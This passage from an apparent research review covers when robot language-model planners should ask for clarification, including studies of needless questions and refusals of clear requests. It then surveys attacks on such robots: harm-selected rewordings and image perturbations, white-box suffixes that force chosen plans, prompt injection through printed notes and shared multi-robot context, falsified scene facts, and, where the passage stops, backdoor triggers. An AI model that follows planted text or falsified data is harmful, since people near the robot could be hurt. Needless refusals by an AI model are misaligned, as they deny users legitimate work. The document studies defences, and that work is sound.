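TOCC helped most when the wording was already clear, bringing success back to about the level that Llama reached without any conversation. Much of its benefit therefore probably comes from removing distracting text. It recovered less of the loss from vague wording, and the gap between explicit and implicit requests grew from 24.8 to 29.7 points. Telling the model to reason step by step hardly changed the success rate, and giving it worked examples reduced success.

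These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may resolve many more of the references. The benchmark also scores only completed tasks, so a model gets no credit for asking which object is meant, even though that might be the best response when the short conversation omits the phrase that names the object.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, an influential early method for deciding when a language-model planner should ask a person. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's confidence scores to build a set of options that probably contains the right one. The method works as follows:

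1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the request, and suggests four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. Before deployment, the researchers repeat these steps for N example situations in which they know the right answer. For each one they calculate κ, which is 1 minus the score of the right option.
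4. They sort the values of κ from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error rate they are willing to accept and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This value is q̂.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are nine calibration examples and the acceptable error rate is 20%. The correct options in those examples scored 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. Since ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, the cutoff is the eighth-smallest κ, which is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The robot therefore keeps any option that scores at least 0.35.

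The kitchen has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl, and a person makes one of two requests.

| Option | Score for "put the bowl in the microwave" | Score for "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Use the plastic bowl | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Use the metal bowl | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| The other three options combined | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Both bowls pass the threshold for the first request, so the robot asks which one to use. Only the plastic bowl passes for the second, so the robot uses it without asking.

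The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its κ is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. The robot drops the right option only if the new κ ranks ninth or tenth, which happens at most 20% of the time. In general:

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the person always picks the right option when asked, the robot chooses the right action at least 80% of the time. For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score that the right action receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

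The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. At a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5.

Ren and colleagues also tested the PaLM 2 version on a real robot in an office kitchen. Without help, it chose the right plan in 62% of trials and completed the task in 51%. With KnowNo, these figures rose to 87% and 76%. The guarantee does not cover the remaining gap between planning and execution, because it assumes that the robot's skills work. It also assumes that the scene description includes every relevant object. In a multi-step food-sorting task, the robot needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

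### When the guarantee stops holding

The argument about ranks requires the calibration examples and the new situation to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that a guarantee calibrated on one distribution is therefore valid only on that distribution. For robots, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several changes that break exchangeability, including new surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

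Suppose the robot in the example moves to a kitchen full of unfamiliar appliances, where the right action scores below 0.35 for 40% of requests. The set now contains the right option only 60% of the time, although the threshold was calibrated for 80%. If only one option passes the threshold and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking.

One solution is to calibrate again in the new kitchen. Ren and colleagues took about 1.5 hours to label the calibration data for single-step tasks and four hours to label 400 multi-step examples. Later methods still need representative examples. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to work with conformal prediction but draws its calibration scenarios from a fixed distribution.

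Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all requests. If 80% of requests are clear, a robot could handle all of those correctly, fail on every ambiguous one and still meet an 80% target.

### AmbiK's paired tasks

Ivanova and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks to test whether a method responds to ambiguity itself. The two tasks in a pair share a scene and differ by only a few words. For example, one asks the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the other into "a mug". The text-only dataset divides the ambiguous tasks into three types.

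| Type | Share of pairs | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 42% | Which mug to use for coffee | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Which appliance to use for toasting bread | Usually infer |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to use in the microwave | Usually infer, although an unnecessary question matters less |

A good method would have the robot ask about nearly all the preference tasks and few of the others. The table shows how often the robot asked under two methods. LofreeCP also uses conformal prediction, but it estimates confidence by sampling several answers instead of using the model's probabilities.

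| Method and language model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

No combination asked substantially more often when a preference was missing. A third conformal method, LAP, also accounts for whether each action is possible and safe, but asked about no more than 9% of any type. A simpler method, which had the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", never asked.

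Ivanova and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence. The GPT models in particular scored their first choice much higher than the alternatives, so the set usually contained only one option. The tasks are also harder than those in KnowNo's own dataset, which involve a single step and only three or four objects. When they ran KnowNo on that dataset with GPT-3.5, its success rate was 79%.

The AmbiK results may understate what KnowNo can do. With GPT-4, its sets contained the key words of the intended action in only 9% of clear tasks and 2% of preference tasks, far below the 80% target. The published prompts offer four options and leave out "an option not listed here", so the set could not include the right action if the model failed to generate it. The keyword test may also have missed some valid answers.

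### Wrong actions and needless questions

Newer planners also tend to guess. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated, each with a photograph of the scene. The models only had to write plans, and a response counted as correct if it asked for clarification or declined to act. The share of correct responses ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

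The models correctly held back from acting in 41.3% of cases where an object was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction fitted more than one object. When GPT-5.4 wrongly went ahead, it was most often because it had arbitrarily picked one plausible target. Giving it more time to reason made it hold back less often.

On 1,000 of the tasks, a simple prompt to hold back when necessary raised the rate of holding back from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But these tests included no clear instructions, so a planner that questioned every instruction would have scored 100%, and the results don't measure how many needless questions the new prompt would cause.

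Derner's CATWAY is meant to balance the two kinds of error by giving each one a penalty. The penalties are judgements that the robot's operator can change.

| Robot's response | Clear request | Ambiguous request | Impossible request | Unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each kind of request and chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. Suppose it believes a request is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous. Acting has an expected cost of 5(1 − p) and asking has an expected cost of p, so it should act only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the request is either clear or unsafe, acting has an expected cost of 20(1 − p) and asking has an expected cost of p + 2(1 − p), so the threshold rises to 18/19, or about 95%.

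CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the request ten times and then rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky it is. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household requests combines these answers. Derner tested the method on written requests with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step.

On 441 new household requests, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when a simple prompt asked the models to choose between acting, asking and refusing. Telling the models the costs lowered their average to 0.57. CATWAY never acted on an unsafe request, but the simple prompt did so only once across all six versions, so most of the reduction must have come from avoiding other errors. However, CATWAY acted on only 72% of clear requests, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. Someone who minds interruptions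 more than Derner's weighting allows for might prefer a robot that uses the simple prompt.

Poor calibration can lead to many more needless questions. When Derner used only the ten classifications, two of the six versions never acted on a clear request. Those models nearly always gave the same answer ten times, even when it was wrong, so the fitted rule called for a question even after ten votes for "clear".

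The study also tested a rule based on KnowNo's conformal sets. Derner calibrated this rule and CATWAY on household requests, then applied them unchanged to an assembly robot and a delivery robot. The average cost was 0.053 for the conformal rule, 0.052 for CATWAY and 0.31 for the simple prompt. KnowNo's guaranteed success rate no longer applied in these settings, but the rule still made good decisions.

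### What a question is worth

The value of a question also depends on how likely the robot is to be right without it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked this out for a simulated robot that has failed at a task and has to diagnose the cause. The same reasoning applies to an unclear request. They set the cost of a correct repair at 1, a wrong repair at 10 and a question at 3. A wrong diagnosis costs 11 in total, 10 for the wrong repair and 1 for the correct one. A scripted person gave the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

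Act: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

Ask: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have the same expected penalty when p, the robot's chance of being right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because the expected penalty is 3 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the question itself carries a penalty of only 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82, and if it carries a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

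Pathak and Krishna found that six small open models largely ignored the penalty for asking a question. Three of them asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. The models' stated confidence was not a useful indicator of whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and explicit penalties.

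Without asking questions, four of the models did no better than always guessing the most common cause, but after asking they chose the right cause in 70% to 81% of cases. However, the scripted person who answered them used the same words as the model's list of options. With more natural replies, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. Two of the four models coped well with the change, so the benefit of asking depends partly on how well the model understands the answer.

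Which question the robot asks also matters. Suppose a person wants one of four mugs, all equally likely. One is red and three are white; two are tall and two are short. Asking about height always leaves two mugs, while asking about colour leaves three mugs 75% of the time. The first question provides 1 bit of information and the second about 0.81.

A more informative question may still be worse if it is hard to answer, for example if the person can't easily judge which mugs count as tall. A wrong or hesitant answer can lead to further questions. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) therefore proposes a method that weighs how much a question narrows the choice against how easy it is to answer.

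## Wording and images altered to cause failure

Unlike a user who makes a vague request, an attacker wants the robot to fail, and can try many wordings or images beforehand and use only the most harmful one. Most of the tests so far averaged over changes that were not chosen for the harm they do, so they give little idea of what an attacker could achieve.

### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker can change, what they know about the robot and what they want it to do.

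*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by where false information first enters the robot. An attack that alters the pixels of a camera image enters through perception, even if it results in a bad plan or a collision. The entry point affects who could carry out the attack. Anyone in the room can speak to the robot, but editing its internal list of detected objects usually requires access to its software.

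White-box attackers can use the model's internal weights to calculate which change to an input brings the model closer to failure, while black-box attackers have to try inputs and observe the results. Much of the research assumes the stronger, white-box attacker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on machine vision in one table, and 20 of them are white-box.

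An attacker may want to cause one particular action (a targeted attack) or any failure (an untargeted one). Untargeted attacks are usually easier, because a single wrong step can ruin a task. *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a formula that puts the probability of a mistake over T steps at roughly δT², where δ is the probability of an error at each step. With δ = 1% and T = 20, δT² is 4, which can't be a probability. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The formula works better as a limit on the average number of wrong steps. If every step after the first error also goes wrong, the robot gets about 2 of the 20 steps wrong on average, which is within the limit of 4.

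### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let s(x) be a robot's success rate in scene x, and s(x, c) its success rate there after change c. Then, over all the changes that the threat model allows:

Average loss = average over x of [s(x) − average over c of s(x, c)]

Worst-case loss = average over x of [max over c of (s(x) − s(x, c))]

Suppose a robot always succeeds with the original wording in three kitchens, and an attacker may use any of three rewordings.

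| Wording | Kitchen A | Kitchen B | Kitchen C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rewording | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Second rewording | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Third rewording | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The average loss is 33 percentage points. An attacker who has to use the same rewording in every kitchen causes the same loss, but one who can choose a different rewording for each kitchen makes the robot fail every time.

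Researchers cannot test every possible sentence or image, so they report the loss under the most harmful changes they found. The worst-case loss is at least this large and may be larger. The reported loss also depends on which changes are allowed. Wu and colleagues require the new instruction to stay within a set distance of the original, since an attacker could otherwise appear to succeed by asking for a different task.

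### Reworded instructions and altered images

Wu and colleagues tested three systems. They gave KnowNo, a language-model planner, only text. Instruct2Act has a language model write short programs that control a simulated arm. VIMA, which is closer to a VLA, was trained on robot demonstrations. It takes an instruction and images and chooses where the arm should pick things up and put them down.

The study had five versions between February 2024 and March 2025, and its main figures changed along with the systems and tasks. The third version is *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (2024), and the fourth is *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (2024).

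| Version | Systems | Reported loss | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, February 2024 | KnowNo, VIMA, Instruct2Act | 21.2% for wording, 30.2% for images | Not stated in the abstract |
| Fourth, June 2024 | VIMA | 19.4% for wording, 29.1% for images | Percentage points |
| Fifth, March 2025 | VIMA, Instruct2Act | 22.2% for one system, 14.6% for the other | Not stated in the abstract |

The June figures match the differences between the success rates in that version, so they are percentage points despite the % sign. The losses would be about 23% and 34% of VIMA's normal success rate.

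The researchers called these changes attacks in 2024, but by the fifth version they called them ordinary variations that need no ill intent. The later description fits the averaged results, since most of the changes came from a fixed list of alterations that anyone might make by accident. But the June version also includes a rule that selects changes for the harm they do while keeping the input similar to the original. The table averages VIMA's success over four simulated tasks, with 150 scenes per task for each change.

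| What changed | No change | Average over the list | Selected for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 85.4% | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| Images | 85.4% | 56.2% | 6.5% |

Selection raised the loss from 29 points to 79 for images and from 19 points to 29 for wording. On a simple pick-and-place task, VIMA's success rate was 66% under the most harmful single type of rewording and 50% under the selection rule, so the rule presumably chose different rewordings for different scenes, as in the kitchen example.

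The nine image changes varied so much in effect that the average loss for images describes hardly any of them. Blurring, noise, a colour filter and a white rectangle each reduced performance by between 2 and 8 points. Rotating, cropping and distorting the image each reduced it by about 68, even though the rotation was never more than 2 degrees. A slightly rotated image makes objects appear in the wrong place, which would also mislead a conventional planner that took its coordinates from the same camera. This displacement can't fully explain the loss, because shifting the entire image by 5% of its size moved objects further and lowered performance by only 11 points.

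VIMA resisted blur and noise partly because the simulator gave it the correct outline of every object. Instruct2Act had to find the outlines itself. In the February version, poor image quality cut its success on the pick-and-place task from 47.4% to 12.1%, while VIMA still succeeded every time. When the researchers inserted a false object into VIMA's outlines, its average success over the four June tasks fell to 61.2%. An attacker would need access to the robot's software to insert a false object directly.

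### Rewordings that change the task

VIMA's drop in performance on reworded instructions probably overstates its fragility, because some of the rewordings changed what the instruction meant. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate how well the rewordings preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those that replaced adjectives or nouns averaged between 0.05 and 0.21, depending on the task. Many of these replaced a plain colour or object name with a long, flowery description.

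The problem is worst in a task where the robot moves an object through several containers in order and then returns it. Wu and colleagues note that the rewordings of this task tended to leave out crucial steps. VIMA's success on it fell from 48% to 11%, but a robot that correctly followed an incomplete instruction would also fail. Without this task, the average loss from rewording is about 13 percentage points instead of 19.

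Rewording did more harm when the objects were new to VIMA. On the pick-and-place task, it lowered performance by 30 points with familiar objects and 46 with unfamiliar ones, while the image changes had about the same effect in both cases.

In the February tests, Wu and colleagues found that KnowNo coped well with simple or longer paraphrases. Its success rate fell to 32.0% when they replaced adjectives, 18.7% when they used a rewording that subtly altered the meaning, and 15.3% when they replaced nouns. KnowNo's statistical guarantee offers no protection here, because an attacker can pick requests unlike the calibration examples.

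### Forcing a particular plan

*Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced EIRAD, an early dataset for testing targeted attacks on language-model planners. It contains 1,000 ordinary requests that GPT-3.5 wrote about the objects in 100 pictures of simulated rooms. For half of the requests, GPT-3.5 also wrote an unrelated task that the attacker wants done instead. Of these 500 tasks, 450 are harmless and 50 are harmful, such as breaking a mirror.

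The attack is white-box. It adds text to the end of the request and uses the model's weights to adjust that text until one step of the plan closely resembles the target. The untargeted version aims for any plan unrelated to the request. The table shows how often the attack worked.

| Planner | Harmless target | Harmful target | Any unrelated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaPA | 72% | 22% | 100% |
| Otter | 95% | 86% | 80% |
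| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 92% | 57% |

The Llama figures look odd. The targets were unrelated to the requests, so an attacker who can force a chosen target in 97% of cases should be able to force some unrelated plan at least as often. The 57% therefore probably reflects a weaker search rather than a more robust model. When the researchers tried an older attack on TaPA, it forced only 32% of the harmless targets, compared with 72% for their own. Success rates depend on the attack as well as the planner, so a low rate is weak evidence that a planner is safe.

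These percentages are also based on written plans, and a plan counts if just one step matches. People judged that the robot could carry out 72% to 95% of the plans from successful targeted attacks and just under half of those from successful untargeted ones, but no robot tried to execute them. The planners are open models from early in this research, so the figures may not apply to current models. An attacker would also need access to a model's weights to use this method directly.

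### Searching for harmful combinations

A robot can receive misleading information without an attacker, for example when a sensor fails. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025), Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues at the University of Illinois searched for combinations of wording and sensor faults that make a language model unreliable. In their main test, the model drove a simulated car on a highway. It read a text description of the traffic and chose whether to speed up, slow down, merge left, merge right or carry on.

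The method, adaptive stress testing, works like this:

1. Software freezes the simulation at one moment.
2. It changes the text in one of nine ways. It can remove a type of sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples, or ask for cautious or aggressive driving.
3. The language model makes five decisions from the altered text.
4. The software scores how undesirable those decisions are.
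5. It adds further changes, concentrating on the combinations that have raised the score most, while still trying some new ones.

One of the scores measures how much the five decisions disagree:

H = −η Σ (Cₐ/N) log(Cₐ/N)

Here Cₐ is the number of times the model chose action a, N is the number of decisions, and η scales H to between 0 and 1. H is 0 if all five decisions are the same, about 0.42 if three are to speed up and two to slow down, and 1 if all five differ. Another score uses the simulator's rewards to look for crashes.

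The driving style has two settings, any of 15 sets of sensor readings can remain, and the examples, noise and shuffling can each be on or off, which gives 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible combinations. The table shows how often a combination produced at least three different actions among the five decisions, averaged over 20 traffic situations.

| Language model | Search of nearly all combinations | Search of about 60 combinations |
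|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.0 8B | 24% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can replace a full one, which is useful because testing all the combinations in 20 situations takes 24,000 model responses. But a good search should find a higher share of bad combinations than the full set contains, and here the shares are nearly equal. A random sample of 60 would have found about as many bad combinations. This count ignores severity, so the search may still have been better at finding the worst cases.

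Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. A driver with no information about lanes might reasonably hesitate, and a request for aggressive driving can change which action is right. A model can be consistently wrong, so the crash score is a useful addition.

Adaptive stress testing usually looks for the most likely path to a failure (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018), whereas an attacker does not care how unlikely a change would be by accident. The Illinois version treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely, which makes it more like a worst-case search, although an engineer could add a penalty for rare faults.

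### Attacks on VLAs

An attacker can directly influence a VLA's movements through the images it receives. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 failed most trials with camera changes that weren't designed to cause failure, so an attacker who can move the camera may not need a sophisticated method. Rewording is probably a weaker attack on VLAs that largely ignore their instructions, but the owners of those VLAs also can't redirect them with words.

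An attack that works on several models is more dangerous because the attacker can develop it on a freely available one. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that many systems share the same image encoders, the networks that turn pixels into numbers for the rest of the model. An attack on a shared encoder could therefore affect every robot that uses it. Shared encoders are a good reason to test whether attacks transfer between models, but they don't guarantee transfer, because the rest of the model and the cameras also matter. In LIBERO-VPro, for example, LaWAM and π0.5 depended on different cameras, so an attack on a single camera could severely impair one model and affect the other much less. Chakraborty and colleagues found that each language model drove differently, and they warn against using one model to predict how another will behave.

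Attacks on real robots face further obstacles. Unlike an edited image file, a printed pattern has to work in changing light, sometimes while partly covered, and from different distances and angles as the robot moves. On the other hand, Liu, Guo and colleagues note that a small error at one step can alter the next camera image and grow over a long task.

An attack can be called "physical" without having been tried on a robot. Li, Zheng and colleagues label 14 of the 29 vision attacks in their table as physical, but the table lists a simulator among the test data for five of those. Most attacks in the table target object detectors, trackers and similar components, many of them for driving. Fooling a detector is a step towards making a robot fail, but the robot might still recover if it has a second camera or looks again before grasping.

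### Defences

*Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* reports a small test of a defence against rewording, in which a GPT-based program tried to restore the original instruction before VIMA received it. Across 50 scenes per condition, VIMA succeeded 98% of the time with the original wording and 86% to 92% of the time with restored wording. Without the defence, it had succeeded 66% to 77% of the time on this task under the same types of rewording.

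This was a favourable test because the program had 30 worked examples covering all four types of rewording, and VIMA's original instructions follow a fixed pattern with a small vocabulary. Ordinary speech is much harder to restore because it has no standard form. The test also did not include an attacker who knew about the program and searched for wordings it would restore incorrectly.

Wu and colleagues also suggest training on altered inputs, adding sensors, and having the robot ask for help when it is uncertain, as KnowNo does. KnowNo still performed worse when the wording changed, which shows the limits of asking for help, since a robot that is confidently wrong won't ask. Extra cameras have limits too, because the robot needs a way to tell which view to trust when the views disagree.

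According to Huang and colleagues, defences designed for chatbots often don't work on robots. A filter for harmful language can't catch a polite request that leads the robot to the wrong mug, or a camera image rotated by 2 degrees, because neither contains harmful language.

Liu, Guo and colleagues gathered 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026, and found that the defences cluster around the robot's actions. Some, for example, are monitors that check or correct a movement as it happens. A monitor can stop a collision whatever caused it, but it may not flag a smooth, safe grasp of the wrong object. It also has to be fast enough to keep up with the robot. If a VLA sends 20 commands a second, the monitor has at most 50 milliseconds to check each one before it takes effect, which rules out querying a large language model about every movement.

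The evidence for defences is less direct than the evidence for attacks. Of the attack records, 50 directly study a language model, VLA or similar model in a robot's control loop, compared with 36 of the defence records. Many of the others come from related fields such as autonomous driving, so their results may not apply to a robot arm in a kitchen.

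## Planted text and tampered models

A distorted image or a reworded request can make a robot misunderstand its task. An attacker can also give the robot a different task by placing text where its language model will read it. Other attackers give the model false information about the scene, tamper with it before anyone installs it, or phrase a request so that the model breaks its safety rules.

### Why a planner can mistake data for instructions

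A language-model planner usually receives the user's request, the scene description and its memory of earlier steps as one long text, called its context. Suppose someone asks for a mug and there is a note on the kitchen counter. If the robot's camera software can read text, the note's words end up in the same context as the request. The model should treat the request as an instruction and the note as information about the kitchen, but nothing in the format forces it to tell them apart.

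Prompt injection means planting instructions in such data. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a training method to resist it, attributes the problem to confusion between the prompt, which should control the model, and the data, which should only inform it. Defenders therefore put untrusted data in a separately labelled part of the context and train the model on simulated attacks to follow only the trusted part. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still processes the planted text.

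Untrusted text can reach a robot through typed messages, printed words in the camera's view, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's own memory and messages from other agents (*AuthGuard-R*, 2026).

A conventional planner doesn't have this weakness because it reads only facts in a fixed form. In PDDL, the kitchen might include these:

```
(at mug counter)
(at note counter)
```

The goal is in a separate part of the PDDL file. The planner can work out how to move the note but cannot read its text. It treats the listed facts as true, so a false entry such as `(at mug cupboard)` would still give it the wrong location for the mug. The protection is also weaker when a language model writes the file, as in LLM+P, because a planted instruction could affect the translation.

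### Notes in the robot's view

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a printed note could redirect a robot that sorts fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They gave three vision-language models an overhead photograph of the table and asked each for a plan. They counted an attack as successful if the plan used the item and basket that the note's author wanted. Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

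The study's 5,670 trials overstate the amount of evidence. It tested each model ten times on each of 180 combinations of attack note, table layout and command, at a setting that makes the model's answers nearly identical every time. No robot carried out the plans, and all three models are well behind current ones.

Notes redirected Gemini more often when the command was more detailed. The rate rose from 21.3% of trials when the command only asked for a fruit to go in the blue basket to 41.2% when it spelled out the sorting rule for every basket, perhaps because a note can amend a stated rule. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note when it explained its plan, so the models had read the note and treated it as legitimate.

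Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences. Telling the model to disregard text in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and a second round of checking stopped 85% to 100%. Masking all text in the image stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading labels or doing the RoboQuest task that requires reading the underside of a mug.

### Injection in robot teams

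When several robots share one language model, planted text could affect robots that never came near it. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied this in a simulated kitchen, using GPT-4o-mini and a planning system called LLaMAR. In LLaMAR, one module divides the task into subtasks, another chooses each robot's next action, and a third checks progress.

The researchers planted text through two channels. In the direct channel, they added it to the task instruction, as an attacker might after breaking into a task queue. In the indirect channel, they added it to the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a sign on the wall. LLaMAR cannot read signs, so the researchers inserted the words into the list of observations. They therefore regard the attack's success rates as an upper bound, since a robot reading signs through a real camera would misread some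 of the text.

A single robot put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge in 7 of 10 runs without an attack. The table shows how planted text affected this task. The attacker's short goal was to break a mug and an egg, and the longer goal was a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in a closed microwave. The task success column covers five styles of wording with the short goal, and the other two columns cover the three styles tested with both goals.

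| Where the text entered | Task success | Attacker's steps completed, short goal | Attacker's steps completed, longer goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | 16% | 57% | 45% |
| Observations | 32% | 63% | 15% |

Wording mattered a great deal, with task success at 7 in 10 after a plain command and zero after two of the other styles. The channel made little difference to the short goal, but the longer goal rarely succeeded when planted in the observations. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that only the action module received the planted observations, so the attacker's steps never entered the overall plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their later two-robot tests, planted observations entered the list of subtasks in three of five runs.

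Checking only whether the robot finished its task would miss some of these attacks, because in 10 of the 80 single-robot runs the robot completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal.

In teams of two, planted text in the first robot's observations led the second robot to attempt at least one harmful action in all five runs, and in three of five when the researchers repeated the test. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. The researchers attribute the difference to the order of the robots in the prompt, because they think the first robot's action is already set when the model reaches the second robot's observations. But a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes any actions. The model may instead have tended to assign the harmful task to the second robot, which also did most of the harmful work when both robots had received the text.

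As a defence, Nagaraja and colleagues called the model separately for each robot, giving it only that robot's observations. The second robot then took no harmful actions in five runs, and the share of the attacker's steps that the team completed fell from 90% to 50%. The first robot still followed the text in its own observations. The robots still shared a memory, and text designed to exploit this led the second robot to take a harmful action in one of five runs, after it had finished its task. The researchers suggest ending a run as soon as the task is complete, but they did not test this.

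Most of these results come from five runs per condition. Task success was sometimes higher under attack than without one. In one test with three robots, for example, it was 4 in 5 instead of 2 in 5. The researchers think the other two robots worked harder to compensate, but with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

### False facts and a harmless request

An attacker may be able to misdirect a robot without planting an instruction. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the user's request unchanged and altered only the scene description that the planner read. They assume the attacker can change a few existing entries, such as an object's location, its properties or whether the last step worked, but cannot add a command or alter the model, the robot's skills or the objects themselves. If the mug is on the table but the description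 places it in the cupboard, a harmless request for the mug sends the robot to the cupboard.

The researchers tested three language models in three simulated environments. They counted the attack as successful at the planning stage if the planner produced a plan for the attacker's goal, and at the execution stage if that goal was met in the simulator at the end. The percentages cover only the tasks that the planner completed when there was no attack.

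| Language model | VirtualHome, plan | VirtualHome, execution | RLBench, plan | RLBench, execution | AI2-THOR, plan | AI2-THOR, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0% | 47.1% | 97.4% | 42.1% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 98.2% | 63.6% | 91.4% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 91.1% | 44.4% | 100.0% | 48.4% | 100.0% | 50.5% |

The false facts misdirected almost every plan in eight of the nine combinations, but the robot achieved the attacker's goal in only 34% to 64% of cases. The other attacks failed for the same reasons ordinary errands fail, such as an object out of reach or a missing step. These failures offer little protection, since a more capable robot would presumably carry out more of the misdirected plans. An attack that fails partway can also spoil the user's errand.

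When Liu and colleagues expressed the same goals as commands in AI2-THOR, the commands misdirected only 6.7% of GPT-5.6-luna's plans and 5.8% of Qwen's, whereas false facts misdirected 47.6% and 100%. Training a model to ignore instructions in its data may therefore do little to protect it from false data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to both, and commands misdirected 88.5% of its plans.

False facts would mislead a conventional planner too, but a language model can respond to them in ways a search algorithm would not. *RIPA* (2026) describes tests with fabricated readings from a laser distance sensor. In one, the readings showed a clear path ahead but obstacles in the other seven directions, and the language model stopped the robot. A route planner with the same readings could have continued straight ahead.

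Liu and colleagues assume that someone has already corrupted the scene description, so their results don't show how difficult that would be. The planners were also unreliable, completing only 25% to 70% of tasks without interference. In a demonstration, altered text made a real humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer. The planner received no camera images, so the researchers wrote the scene description by hand. They propose tracking where each fact came from and comparing facts across sensors, but leave both to future work.

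### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and activated only by a trigger in the input, such as a nonsense word at the end of an ordinary request. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built one for language-model planners in *MuTRAP*, which they presented in 2026 at IROS, a major robotics conference.

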